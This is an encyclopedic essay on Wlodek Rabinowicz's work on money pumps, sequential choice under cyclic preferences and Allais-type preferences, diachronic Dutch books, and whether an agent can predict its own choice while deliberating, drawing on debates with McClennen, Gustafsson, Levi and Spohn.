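# Wlodek Rabinowicz on money pumps, sequential choice and self-prediction

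## Choosing in sequence: foresight, resolve and Rabinowicz's "wise" chooser (1995)

Wlodek Rabinowicz (born 1947) is a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden who works on decision theory, ethics and the theory of value. According to his curriculum vitae (Rabinowicz 2021), he studied in Warsaw until the university expelled him after the student rebellion of March 1968, took his doctorate at Uppsala in 1979 and became professor of practical philosophy at Lund in 1995. That year he published *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), a paper on how an agent should make a sequence of choices. He was still writing on the subject in 2020, and in other papers he asks whether a person can predict a choice while still making it, and how to compare options that are hard to rank.

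Decision theory usually starts from preferences. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz says that an agent prefers A to B if it judges that A would be the one worth choosing if A and B were the only options. An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it cannot rank the three from best to worst.

Preferences can be cyclic without the chooser being confused. In an example Rabinowicz takes from the philosopher George Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each holding one red, one blue and one green ball. The buyer can tell two shades of a colour apart only if they differ enough. Box A has a visibly nicer red than box B, while the red in box C lies between the two and looks the same as either. Similarly, B has a visibly nicer green than C, with A in between, and C has a visibly nicer blue than A, with B in between. Any two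 boxes therefore look alike in two colours and differ visibly only in the third. The buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has followed only the mild rule of preferring the box that looks better in some respect and no worse in any other.

An agent with cyclic preferences can sometimes still make a rational choice from the whole set of options. People who cut across a lawn save time, and no single crossing does visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile. Yet many crossings are worse than none. Someone who could fix the number of crossings in advance might sensibly choose the last number before the damage outweighs the time saved. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if it allows such a choice from the whole set, and vicious if it does not.

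### The standard money pump

The usual charge against cyclic preferences is that they invite exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) credits the argument to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for what it could have kept for free. Suppose the agent holds A. A trader offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and finally A− in exchange for B, where A− is A minus a payment so small that the agent still prefers A− to B. At each step the agent prefers what the trader offers to what it has. After three trades it is back with A and has less money. (Rabinowicz charges a small fee at every trade, which makes no difference to the reasoning.)

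In a decision tree for the problem, the agent accepts or refuses a trade at each fork, or choice node, and each branch ends in an outcome. In the standard pump, a refusal ends the trading, so the agent can keep A by refusing the first trade, stop at C after one trade, stop at B after two, or accept all three and end up with A−.

A myopic chooser takes each offer as if no others would follow. It trades three times and ends with A−.

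Critics objected that the trader wins only because the agent does not know what offers are coming. Rabinowicz accepts the objection, since a better-informed trader can profit from rational customers even when nothing is wrong with their preferences. For the money pump to count against cyclic preferences, the agent must know as much as the trader, including the full list of offers.

A sophisticated chooser uses that knowledge to reason by backward induction, predicting its last choice first and working back to the first offer. At the third offer it would hold B and prefer A−, so it predicts that it would trade. At the second offer it would hold C, and accepting B would therefore lead to A−. It prefers C to A−, so it predicts that it would refuse. Accepting C at the first offer therefore means keeping C, which it prefers to A, so it trades once and stops.

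This escape also works for pumps with more than three items or more than one round. A sophisticated chooser correctly foresees where its first trade will lead, and it makes that trade only if it prefers the final outcome to what it already holds. If the pump ends at the first refusal, the chooser can therefore never finish with something it likes less than what it started with. But the method assumes that the agent would trust its own later rationality at every node, which critics dispute for long series.

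A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed this idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), has the agent survey all the outcomes it could reach. Suppose the cycle is benign and the agent judges B the one to choose from the full menu of A, C, B and A−. It plans to trade twice and refuse the third offer, and it does so. The refusal is the difficult step, because the agent initially preferred A− to B. In McClennen's account, adopting the plan changes that preference, so the agent considers B the better choice by the time it holds B. If the cycle is vicious, there is no best outcome to aim at, and the resolute chooser cannot select a plan. McClennen avoids this case by assuming that a rational agent finds something acceptable in any set of options.

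Rabinowicz's own proposal is the wise chooser, which picks the best of the plans it predicts it would carry out if it adopted them. In the money pump, it considers the plan to stop at B and predicts whether it would turn down A− after adopting that plan. If so, it adopts the plan and ends with B. Otherwise it rejects the plan and stops at C, like the sophisticated chooser. Unlike standard backward induction, this prediction takes into account the effect of adopting a plan. A wise chooser may also expect to choose irrationally later, as long as it allows for this now.

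### Plans begun and not finished

Cyclic preferences are one departure from expected utility theory, in which an agent ranks options by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The main concern of the 1995 paper is a different departure, the violation of the Independence axiom. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article based on the same paper, gives the axiom and an example. Write X*p*Z for a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. Then for any *p* above zero:

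X*p*Z is preferred to Y*p*Z if and only if X is preferred to Y.

The idea is that Z, which the agent gets in both lotteries if luck goes the other way, should not affect the comparison.

The French economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people break this rule. Suppose X is one million dollars for certain, Y is a 10/11 chance of five million and otherwise nothing, Z is nothing, and *p* is 0.11. A cautious person chooses X over Y. But X*p*Z is an 11 per cent chance of one million, while Y*p*Z is a 10 per cent chance of five million, and the same person may well choose Y*p*Z.

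Rabinowicz puts an agent with these preferences at the start of a tree. If it goes up, it gets nothing unless a chance event E occurs, which has probability 0.11. If E occurs, it chooses between X and Y. If it goes down, it gets X if E occurs and nothing if not, plus a bonus of, say, ten dollars either way. At the start, the most attractive plan is to go up and choose Y, since this amounts to Y*p*Z, so the agent goes up. If E then occurs, it faces a plain choice between X and Y, prefers X, and drops its plan. It gets one million dollars, ten less than if it had gone down. If E does not occur, it gets nothing, which is also ten dollars less, so it has made itself worse off in every event, although nothing unforeseen happened and it acted on its preferences throughout. Rabinowicz calls abandoning a plan under such conditions dynamic inconsistency.

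A sophisticated chooser sees that it would not finish the plan, so it goes down and collects the bonus. Foresight therefore protects it here, as it did in the pump. But if the tree is changed so that going down costs a small fee and commits the agent to Y if E occurs, the sophisticated chooser pays the fee. It gives up money to remove its own later option of choosing X, although going up and then choosing Y would bring the same prizes in every event for free. Its defence is that it would never carry out the free plan, and that a plan one will not complete is not a real alternative.

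Teddy Seidenfeld argued that such an agent is still incoherent. Take a plan that leads to Y if E occurs, and replace Y with an amount of cash the agent likes just as much, which for a cautious person might be 600,000 or 700,000 dollars. The plan now offers an 11 per cent chance of that cash instead of a 10 per cent chance of five million, and the agent may no longer find it acceptable. Seidenfeld held that exchanging equally good options at a choice node should never make an acceptable plan unacceptable. Rabinowicz endorses McClennen's answer that someone who violates Independence already rejects the corresponding exchange when chance alone decides whether Y comes up, so Seidenfeld's requirement nearly presupposes the axiom in dispute. Seidenfeld also tried to derive his principle from sophisticated choice. His proof starts with two plans that are identical except that one ends in Y and the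 other in its cash equivalent, and it assumes that both are acceptable. But the Allais agent, looking ahead from the beginning, strictly prefers the plan with Y. Rabinowicz concludes that the proof fails at its first step, at least if the agent would follow either plan once they had started it.

These disputes stem from conflicting assumptions about planning. In *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), a chapter of his book, McClennen reports that if an agent's way of evaluating options breaks certain ordering or independence conditions, one can construct a decision tree in which the agent must either abandon a plan or give up some other condition on sequential choice. Sophisticated and resolute choosers differ over two of those other conditions. One is separability, the assumption that what is rational at a later choice does not depend on earlier choices or plans. As Verbeek explains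 in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), an agent that accepts separability treats each remaining choice as if it were facing the options for the first time. The other, which Rabinowicz calls Reduction to Normal Form, is the assumption that a plan is acceptable in a series of choices exactly when it would be acceptable if the agent could choose it once and leave the execution to a robot.

The sophisticated chooser keeps separability and gives up reduction. It would hand a robot the plan of going up and choosing Y, but it does not trust itself to carry out that plan. The resolute chooser lets its earlier plan shape its later preferences, so it keeps reduction and gives up separability. In the 1995 paper Rabinowicz rejects both separability and reduction as general requirements. Separability fails when a plan influences later preferences, and reduction fails when that influence is too weak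 for the agent to carry out a plan that would suit a robot. In the first Allais tree, a wise chooser that can count on its resolve goes up and later takes Y if E occurs, while one that cannot goes down for the ten dollars.

### Whether rationality demands resolve

McClennen argues that resolute choice is more than merely permissible. He relies on the same standard that makes the money pump look damaging: an agent has chosen badly if it ends up worse off by its own lights however events turn out. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he applies this standard to the sophisticated chooser, who accepts an entrepreneur's offer to see that a plan is carried out for a modest fee. The sophisticated chooser could have had the same result and kept the fee by carrying out the plan itself, as a resolute chooser does. Anyone who condemns the myopic chooser for ending with A− when it could have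 kept A, but doesn't object to the fee, needs to explain the difference.

McClennen himself raises the obvious objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If so, the free plan was never available and the sophisticated chooser has lost nothing. Rabinowicz does not accept this objection. He thinks that everyone has some ability to bind their later choices, more over short stretches than long ones, and that training can improve it. He also rejects the complaint that a resolute agent has changed the problem by adding a single grand choice at the start, because the agent could still depart from the plan at every step.

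McClennen and David Gauthier, who defends a similar view, hold that rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even if it sometimes calls for an act that does not serve them best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the implications with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a person one million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. A person who expects to see no point in drinking once paid will find it hard to form the intention. A resolute person can form it and collect the money, but then has to drink. Gauthier and McClennen accept that drinking is rational. Many philosophers find this incredible and take the puzzle as a reason to doubt that the most profitable way of deliberating must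 be the rational one. Verbeek adds David Velleman's objection that choosing among procedures by their success already applies a procedure of rational choice, so success cannot settle which procedure is correct without begging the question.

Rabinowicz's more basic objection is to the step from valuing self-control to demanding it. Self-control over time is, in his phrase, "simply a desideratum". The rationality of each decision in a series depends on what the person believes and values when making it. Whether they can control their later decisions is one fact to take into account. Someone who can rely on a resolution may therefore have reason to choose differently from someone who cannot, without either making a mistake.

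He supports this with the example of a married couple who own things in common but trade separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences, but a trader can sell the wife C for A, then sell the husband B for C, and then sell the wife A− for B. The couple has paid to return to where it began, though each spouse traded sensibly and both may have foreseen this. Better coordination would help them, but its absence does not make either spouse irrational. Rabinowicz sees no essential difference when one person makes the separate decisions at different times.

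The comparison proves that sensible decisions can add up to a sure loss. It is less persuasive about a single life, because the spouses want different things, whereas the agent in the money pump has the same preferences at every step and bears the whole loss. Rabinowicz grants that creatures who make plans must be integrated over time to some extent, and argues only that this integration need not reach very far. Michael Bratman, whose work on planning he cites, goes further and holds that there is general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. Bermúdez (2010), by contrast, argues that resolute choice looks compelling from a perspective that cannot guide action, which fits Rabinowicz's insistence on judging a choice from the agent's perspective when making it. Rabinowicz's answer to McClennen is strong if rationality is a property of single decisions, but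 much weaker if it belongs to whole courses of action, as McClennen and Gauthier believe.

The wise chooser's protection against money pumps is limited by its self-control. If its earlier resolutions do not influence its later choices, it may choose just as a sophisticated chooser would, and is then vulnerable to any pump that works despite foresight, such as the one Rabinowicz discovered in the autumn of 1997.

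## Money pumps that foresight does not stop (1997 to 2022)

In 1995 Rabinowicz shared the common view that foresight stops a money pump, because an agent that reasons backward from the last offer trades once and keeps C. In the autumn of 1997, while thinking about a draft by the Toronto philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, he noticed that this result depends on the standard pump's assumption that a refusal ends the trading. If the trader keeps coming back after refusals, the same agent pays despite its foresight.

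The traditional case against cyclic preferences is that a trader can exploit an agent who has them, and that this proves them irrational. In his 2000 paper, Rabinowicz accepts that even a far-sighted agent with such preferences can be exploited, but he doubts that this makes the agent irrational.

### A trader who repeats refused offers

The new pump has three stages. The agent holds A, and the trader offers the same trades as before: C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it at the next stage, and the agent knows this from the start. The agent ends with A if it never trades, C if it trades once, B if twice and A− if three times.

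Backward induction begins at the third stage, where the trader offers the agent something it prefers to whatever it holds by then. The agent trades, since no more offers will follow.

At the second stage the agent holds C if it accepted the first offer and A if it refused. An agent holding C will get A− at the last stage if it accepts B now, and B if it refuses. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts. An agent holding A will get B if it accepts C, and C if it refuses. It prefers B to C, so it accepts in this case too.

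At the first stage, then, the agent expects to trade at both later stages whether or not it trades now. It will therefore end with A− if it accepts the first trade and with B if it refuses. It accepts, makes the two later trades as it foresaw, and ends with A−.

Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for cycles of any length and any number of stages, as long as the fees never reverse a preference. If the agent is going to accept all the remaining offers, accepting the present one takes it exactly one place further round the cycle than refusing would, and it always prefers the next place round. The result holds for both benign and vicious cycles, because the agent compares two final outcomes at a time and never has to choose from the whole set.

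### Trust in one's rationality after a mistake

Backward induction requires the agent to predict what it would do at every later node, including nodes it could reach only by a move that backward induction forbids. This is a well-known weakness, because an agent at such a node would have evidence that it does not always choose rationally, and so reason to doubt its later choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, add that irrational moves might become a habit, which could make the agent's prediction false.

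The pump with repeated offers is open to this objection. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a later book that defends expected utility theory, the paper's co-author Johan Gustafsson shows how the reasoning can fail. Suppose the agent expects that after accepting the first trade it would blunder and finish with C, while after refusing it would choose rationally and finish with B. It prefers B to C, so it refuses. Its expectations are consistent, because accepting would be irrational and it expects to blunder only after an irrational move. It finishes with B and has paid nothing, although it would rather have kept A.

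Rabinowicz knew of the objection in 2000. He replied that in a short series of offers, an agent with a firm initial trust in itself could attribute an earlier lapse to an isolated mistake. This reply is plausible for three offers, but it makes the pump depend on how the agent would explain its own errors. Rabinowicz himself pointed out that the escape from the standard pump does not have this weakness, because only the last node requires a mistake to reach, and the agent has no later choices to predict there. A critic could therefore accept his 1995 argument and reject the pump meant to overturn it.

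Rabinowicz got around the problem by drawing on his earlier work on game theory. A BI-terminating problem is a series of choices in which the move that backward induction recommends always ends the series. In 1998 he had shown that backward induction in such problems requires only the modest assumption that the agent stays rational, and continues to trust its rationality, as long as it has made no irrational move, so what it would do after a mistake doesn't matter.

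Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, applied this to cyclic preferences. The agent again holds A, and is offered B for A, then C for B, and finally A+ for C. It now likes each thing offered less than what it would give up. A+ is A plus a sum of money too small to make the agent prefer A+ to C. A refusal ends the series. At the third offer the agent would keep C. At the second, accepting would leave it with C, so it would keep B. At the first, accepting would leave it with B, so it keeps A. Every recommended move is a refusal, which ends the series, so the problem is BI-terminating. Yet the agent could have had A and the extra money by accepting all three offers.

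This agent loses nothing it already had. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014), a later survey of such arguments, suggests that forgoing a sure benefit might be just as bad as accepting a sure loss. Gustafsson disagrees, because an agent with faultless preferences can also be unable to avoid forgoing a sure benefit. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding a little money to A, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever the agent stops, it would have done better to stop one offer later. If forgoing a benefit were a sign of irrationality, preferring more money to less would be irrational. A convincing case against cyclic preferences must therefore show the agent ending up with a sure loss.

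### The Upfront Money Pump

Two other philosophers had tried to build such a case without backward induction. In Tom Dougherty's version, the agent owns one unit each of A, B and C and receives three offers to swap one unit for another. It prefers to accept each swap whatever it does about the others. But this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's liking for another unit does not depend on how many it already has. It also assumes that accepting one offer does not affect how the agent responds to the next. John Cantwell's version forces the agent to pay for something it could have had for free, but not necessarily for what it owned at the start. The agent may finish with something it prefers to its original holding, and it is unclear who has exploited the agent.

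Gustafsson and Rabinowicz kept backward induction and rearranged the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A. The trader first offers to exchange it for A−, which would leave the agent with A but less money. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. An agent that refuses all three keeps A without paying anything.

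- **Third offer:** the agent would choose between C and A. It prefers C, so it would accept.
- **Second offer:** accepting gives B, and refusing leads to C. It prefers B, so it would accept.
- **First offer:** accepting gives A−, and refusing leads to B. It prefers A−, so it pays.

The agent pays to keep A, which it already has, because it foresees that it would otherwise trade A for something it likes less than A−.

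Each recommended move is an acceptance and ends the series, so the pump is BI-terminating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore replace ordinary backward induction with a proof by contradiction. They first assume that refusing the first offer is rational. The agent then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, still rational and still trusting itself. If refusing the second offer were also rational, the agent would go on to take C when it could have had B, which it prefers. Refusing the second offer is therefore irrational, and the agent would take B. But then refusing the first offer leads to B when the agent could have had A−, which it prefers, so refusing the first offer is irrational, contrary to the assumption. The proof never depends on what the agent would do after a mistake.

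The result overturned Rabinowicz's 2001 claim, repeated in substance in 2014, that nobody could exploit an agent with cyclic preferences in a BI-terminating problem. A footnote in the 2020 paper corrects him and explains how close he had come to finding such a pump. The new pump reverses the 2001 problem by attaching a cost to accepting the first trade instead of a benefit to accepting the last.

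The loss can be large. If the agent would always pay one cent more for the option it prefers, however much it has already spent, a long enough series of offers leads it to pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer.

### The comparison with bets on one's own opinions

The 2020 paper leaves open whether any of this proves cyclic preferences irrational. Rabinowicz had given his reasons for doubt twenty years earlier, in a comparison with a principle about belief called Reflection. According to Reflection, if a person supposes that they will later give a proposition a probability of one half, then on that supposition they should give it one half now.

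People can have good reason to violate Reflection. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting H should not defer to the opinion they will hold afterwards. But in 1984 Bas van Fraassen showed that anyone who violates it, for whatever reason, is open to a diachronic Dutch book. This is a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss.

Rabinowicz works through an example from David Christensen. Let E be the event that the agent's later probability for H is one half. The agent now gives E a probability of 1/5, and gives H a probability of 3/4 on the supposition that E occurs. A bookmaker sells the agent two bets that are fair given these probabilities. The first, on E, costs 1 and pays 5. The second, on H, costs 15 and pays 20, with the price refunded if E does not occur. If E does occur, the bookmaker later buys back the bet on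 H for 10, which is a fair price since the agent's probability for H is then one half.

| Case | Bet on E | Bet on H | Selling the bet back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H both true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| E true, H false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| E false | −1 | refunded | no offer | −1 |

Brian Skyrms argued in 1993 that an agent with foresight cannot escape a persistent bookmaker by refusing the early bets. Rabinowicz discovered Skyrms's note only after finishing his own paper. The bookmaker will offer 10 for a bet on H whenever E occurs, even if the agent bought nothing earlier, and adds a small reward to every bet. Refusing the early bets therefore forfeits their rewards without preventing the later sale, so the agent accepts every bet and takes a loss despite "seeing it coming", as Skyrms put it.

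Rabinowicz concludes that an attitude can be judged by its grounds or by its consequences. The person who expects brainwashing has well-grounded opinions that cost them money, and few would call those opinions irrational. Cyclic preferences may also have good grounds, as when a buyer compares ornaments in several respects. In that case, the fact that a trader could profit from the preferences does not settle whether they are irrational.

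The comparison is imperfect because the person who violates Reflection expects their judgment to get worse, while the agent in the money pump expects its preferences to stay the same. Rabinowicz credits Magnus Jiborn and Edward McClennen with pressing this objection.

He replies with the married couple again, now facing the bookmaker instead of a trader. If the wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about H, the bookmaker can sell her the two early bets and buy the last one back from him. Donald Gillies had proved more generally that anyone can make a Dutch book against a group with shared assets unless all its members assign the same probabilities. Nobody concludes that each member must adopt the others' opinions. The example fits Reflection better than it fits the money pump, because a person's opinions before and after brainwashing differ much as two spouses' opinions might.

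### Whether the preferences are at fault

In *Money Pumps*, Sobel (2001) sided with Rabinowicz. He accepted that the new pump ruins an agent that uses backward induction and that an agent capable of resolute choice would be safe, but he regarded lacking that capacity as a misfortune, not a fault.

Gustafsson defends the opposite view with two principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept by refusing every offer. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation, even if no trader ever appears. Otherwise, a person's rationality would depend on whether they were lucky enough never to meet a trader.

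This makes the distinction between grounds and consequences less useful to Rabinowicz. Gustafsson treats the possibility of the pump as evidence that cyclic preferences fit together badly, much as a contradiction counts against a set of beliefs even if it never causes trouble. He does not claim that such preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that the agent would benefit from losing them. The buyer of ornaments has a reason for each of three preferences, but that is not yet a reason to think it is rational to hold all three.

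He also answers the complaint that the agent could not have kept A. At the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent cannot make its later self refuse B and C, and Gustafsson agrees that paying is the rational choice given its preferences. But only its own cyclic preferences prevent it from keeping A, whereas in the Reflection example the cause is brainwashing. Under a matching principle for beliefs, anyone who sensibly prepared for being brainwashed would count as irrational, so the two cases need to differ somehow. A good candidate for the difference is that the cyclic agent's preferences are stable.

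Gustafsson considers three other ways such an agent might escape the pump. The first is resolute choice, which in McClennen's account works by revising one's preferences once one has a plan. Gustafsson replies that having to give up one's original preferences to be safe only confirms that something was wrong with them. The second is to care about not being pumped, so that A− becomes less attractive when one could have kept A. But an agent that knows it would trade A away later has already lost the chance of keeping it, and Gustafsson thinks it irrational to let a lost opportunity affect the choice between A− and B. The third is a rule of avoiding any move that may lead to an outcome one would not pick from the full set of options. An agent following this rule would refuse A− at the first offer, but the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing is irrational.

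Gustafsson's argument about cyclic preferences is stronger than Rabinowicz's if a requirement of rationality can apply to a series of choices, which Rabinowicz never granted. Both think that each choice in the pump is sensible given the agent's preferences. Gustafsson infers that the preferences must be at fault, but Rabinowicz thinks nothing is at fault, because he takes rationality to govern decisions one at a time.

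### What Rabinowicz changed his mind about

Rabinowicz's later papers keep the conclusion of 2000 but give different grounds for it, in response to a criticism by Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University. Levi argued in 2002 that an agent in the new pump never chooses an option worse than another open to it. The agent cannot choose at the start to refuse every offer, because it can only predict its later choices, not control them. Levi said that such an agent pays a kind of tax on its preferences, and that being liable to a tax is not irrational. He thought that Dutch books made up of simultaneous bets were different, because there the agent could have refused the whole package.

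Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, replied by changing the example. Suppose the agent could settle the whole series of trades at the start but instead takes each offer as it comes. It can then refuse everything, just like someone who faces several bets at once but considers them separately. In both cases the loss depends on deciding piecemeal. An agent that considered the trades or bets together would see that refusing them all was better than accepting them all. Rabinowicz concluded that these arguments support only the conditional advice that people who want to be able to decide matters one at a time should have acyclic preferences.

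By 2006 he was also more willing to call cyclic preferences irrational. In the 2000 paper he said only that if they are irrational, someone must show it by other means. In 2006 he wrote that transitivity, which rules out cycles, seems to have a strong claim to be a canon of rationality, while Reflection is "by no means" rationally required. He did not think money pumps supplied the reason in either case.

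Rabinowicz changed his mind about simultaneous bets. Someone who gives two incompatible events a probability of one half each, but gives a probability of only three quarters to one or the other occurring, will buy a bet on each event for half the prize and sell a bet that either occurs for three quarters of it. They lose a quarter of the prize whatever happens. In 2000 Rabinowicz held that real vulnerability to such a set of bets would prove that something was deeply wrong with a person, though anyone with a little logical insight would avoid it. By 2006 he thought that no argument from exploitation, whether simultaneous or spread over time, could establish that a constraint was rational in itself.

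Levi answered that deciding piecemeal is irrational for someone who could decide on the whole, because it ignores available options. Rabinowicz replied in 2014 that nobody considers every available option. He argued that a reasonable rule requires only that a person considering an act also consider at least one act that would be better whatever happens, if any is available. The piecemeal chooser obeys this rule, because refusing everything is better than accepting everything but not better in every event than accepting the single offer in front of them.

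In the same paper he rejected Levi's argument that cyclic preferences leave an agent unable to choose rationally from the full set of options. That is true of vicious cycles but not of benign ones. He also ranked exploitation through offers spread over time above exploitation through simultaneous bets, the reverse of Levi's order. People often have to leave later decisions until the time comes, so arguments about offers spread over time give them a practical reason to avoid cycles. They would fall for simultaneous bets only if they artificially ignored what they were about to do with the other bets on offer. Levi also treated the cases differently because he held that people cannot predict a choice while they are still deliberating about it.

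## Can you predict a choice while you are making it? (2002 to 2026)

Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. A friend may put odds on whether a diner will order red wine or white, but in Levi's view the diner cannot usefully do the same while still deciding. The idea has roots in Kant, who distinguished seeing an action as an event in nature from seeing it as free. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separated two versions of it:

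- **Weak thesis:** an agent facing a choice does not give any of its options probability one or zero.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent facing a choice does not give its options any probabilities at all.

Many philosophers and decision theorists have held some form of the weak thesis. Rabinowicz argues against the main defenders of the strong thesis, Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

The strong thesis also applies to any event whose probability depends on the choice. Suppose a driver is deciding whether to take the motorway, and gives arriving on time a probability of 0.9 by motorway and 0.5 by the back roads. If the driver also gave arriving on time an overall probability of 0.6, the probability of taking the motorway would have to be (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. So a driver who has no probability for the choice can have no overall probability for arriving on time.

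### What depends on the answer

Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that all players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. Each player then knows that they are rational, so a player who can work out which moves are rational knows which moves they will not make, contrary to the weak thesis. Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, in which players use signals to coordinate, conflicts with the strong thesis because it gives the players shared prior probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) follows Spohn in rejecting such priors.

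Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory faces a similar problem. It evaluates an act A using the probability of each consequence B given A, which is usually defined as P(A and B) / P(A). This ratio is undefined if P(A) is undefined.

Rabinowicz thinks both fields could mostly adapt. An agent might assign probabilities to consequences given its acts without assigning any to the acts themselves, and game theorists could assume only that players believe in one another's rationality. He is less sure that results based on shared priors would still hold.

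Backward induction works either way, because Levi allows people to predict choices they will make later, and a sophisticated chooser needs no other self-predictions. Rabinowicz shows why such predictions matter with a two-player game. The first player can stop at once, which gives each player 9, or pass the move to the second. The second player can stop, which gives both nothing, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between nothing and 10 for each. Passing at the start makes sense only if the first player expects to choose the 10 at the end. Frederic Schick, who extends the weak thesis to future options, would not allow the player to be certain of this.

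### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi both begin by identifying probabilities with betting rates. An agent's betting rate for an event is the price at which the agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the bet's prize. If that price is 90 for a prize of 200, the agent's probability for the event is 0.45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has a betting rate for an act they are choosing. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, an agent prefers option B to option A, but would prefer A if doing it brought a gain of more than 4. One bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, and another costs 4 and pays 6, so the ratio of cost to payout is two thirds in both. The agent buys the first bet and does A, because the gain is 5, but refuses the second, because the gain is only 2. Since the agent's decision to bet depends on the gain rather than the ratio, the agent has no betting rate for A.

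Rabinowicz objects that this agent must be certain of doing A after buying the bet. Deciding to bet on A is not yet deciding to do A, so control over the act is not enough, and the agent must also be certain of its own rationality. But under the weak thesis, no one who can work out which option is rational can be certain of their own rationality. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would therefore require him to deny the weak one.

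Rabinowicz repairs the argument by assuming only that the agent thinks it would probably do A after buying the bet. A is unlikely until someone offers a profitable bet on it. The agent then expects to buy the bet and do A, so A becomes likely. A betting rate is supposed to measure a probability the agent already has, which it cannot do if the offer changes that probability.

The same reasoning applies to future acts, which is a problem because people could not plan by predicting their own behaviour if they had no probabilities for what they will do. A bet today on going to the gym next Friday gives someone a reason to go, so the offer changes the probability that they will. Rabinowicz considers a solution in which the agent forgets the bet immediately after accepting it, so that it provides no motive later. This makes it possible to predict future acts. A defender of the strong thesis can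 add that it does not help with present acts, because someone who chooses the act and the bet at the same moment has no time to forget.

If the two choices are simultaneous, however, they may be a single choice among four options, which is how Levi treats them in his argument. Suppose A is worth 8, B is worth 5, and a bet on A costs 10 and pays 10.

| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 8 | −5 |
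| Refuse the bet | 8 | 5 |

Taking the bet and doing A is as good as any other combination, although the bet cannot make a profit. Levi infers that the agent is willing to pay the full prize for a bet on A, so its betting rate for A is one. B then has probability zero, and Levi holds that an option the agent is certain not to take is not really available. Only the best options would then be available, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, he denies that the agent has probabilities for its options.

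Rabinowicz replies that a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate without being willing to accelerate, since accelerating without changing lanes would be dangerous. Similarly, an agent may be willing to take the bet and do A without being willing to take the bet. If the agent has any doubt about doing A, it should refuse a bet that can only break even or lose. A betting rate is supposed to measure willingness to take the bet on its own.

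He then concedes much of his opponents' case. If someone makes both choices at once, perhaps they cannot consider the bet on its own. If they can, the offer still changes the probability of the act. Either way, a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its current options. Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities are not the same as betting rates. Probability measures strength of belief, and betting is only one way people act on their beliefs.

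An example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) supports this diagnosis, though it doesn't involve a choice. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had a million-dollar bet on it. The bet would interfere with his falling asleep, yet he plainly has a degree of confidence without the bet.

### A bet that gives no motive

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement, the betting commitment, that could in principle reveal a probability for a current option, A. The agent agrees to buy or sell a bet on A at a stated price, and the other party decides which. The agent assigns no probability to either buying or selling, so accepting the commitment gives it no extra reason to do or avoid A.

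Let the price be C and the prize S. Buying the bet has an expected utility of P(A)S − C, and selling it has an expected utility of C − P(A)S. Rabinowicz borrows a rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin for choices under such uncertainty: pick the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Refusing the commitment is worth zero, so the agent should accept only if neither buying nor selling is worth less than zero. Since each expected utility is the negative of the other, both must be exactly zero. The commitment is then fair only when

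P(A) = C/S.

With a probability of 0.6 and a prize of 10, the only fair price is 6. At a price of 5, the agent would expect to lose 1 if the other party made it sell.

The result depends on the agent's decision rule, and an agent following Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would refuse. The required ignorance is also rare. As soon as the agent suspects that it will have to buy, it has a reason to do A. Rabinowicz admits that this is not a promising way to measure anyone's probabilities. The construction shows only that probabilities for current options can have some connection with betting.

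### Whether such probabilities have any use

Spohn had a simpler argument. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so there is no point in assigning them probabilities for their acts. Rabinowicz gives three answers.

He first asks why anyone should discard a harmless probability. Someone may have predicted yesterday, on good evidence, what they would choose today, and starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence. A defender might say that the mind keeps the prediction separate from the part that chooses, but this is unnecessary if the prediction does no harm.

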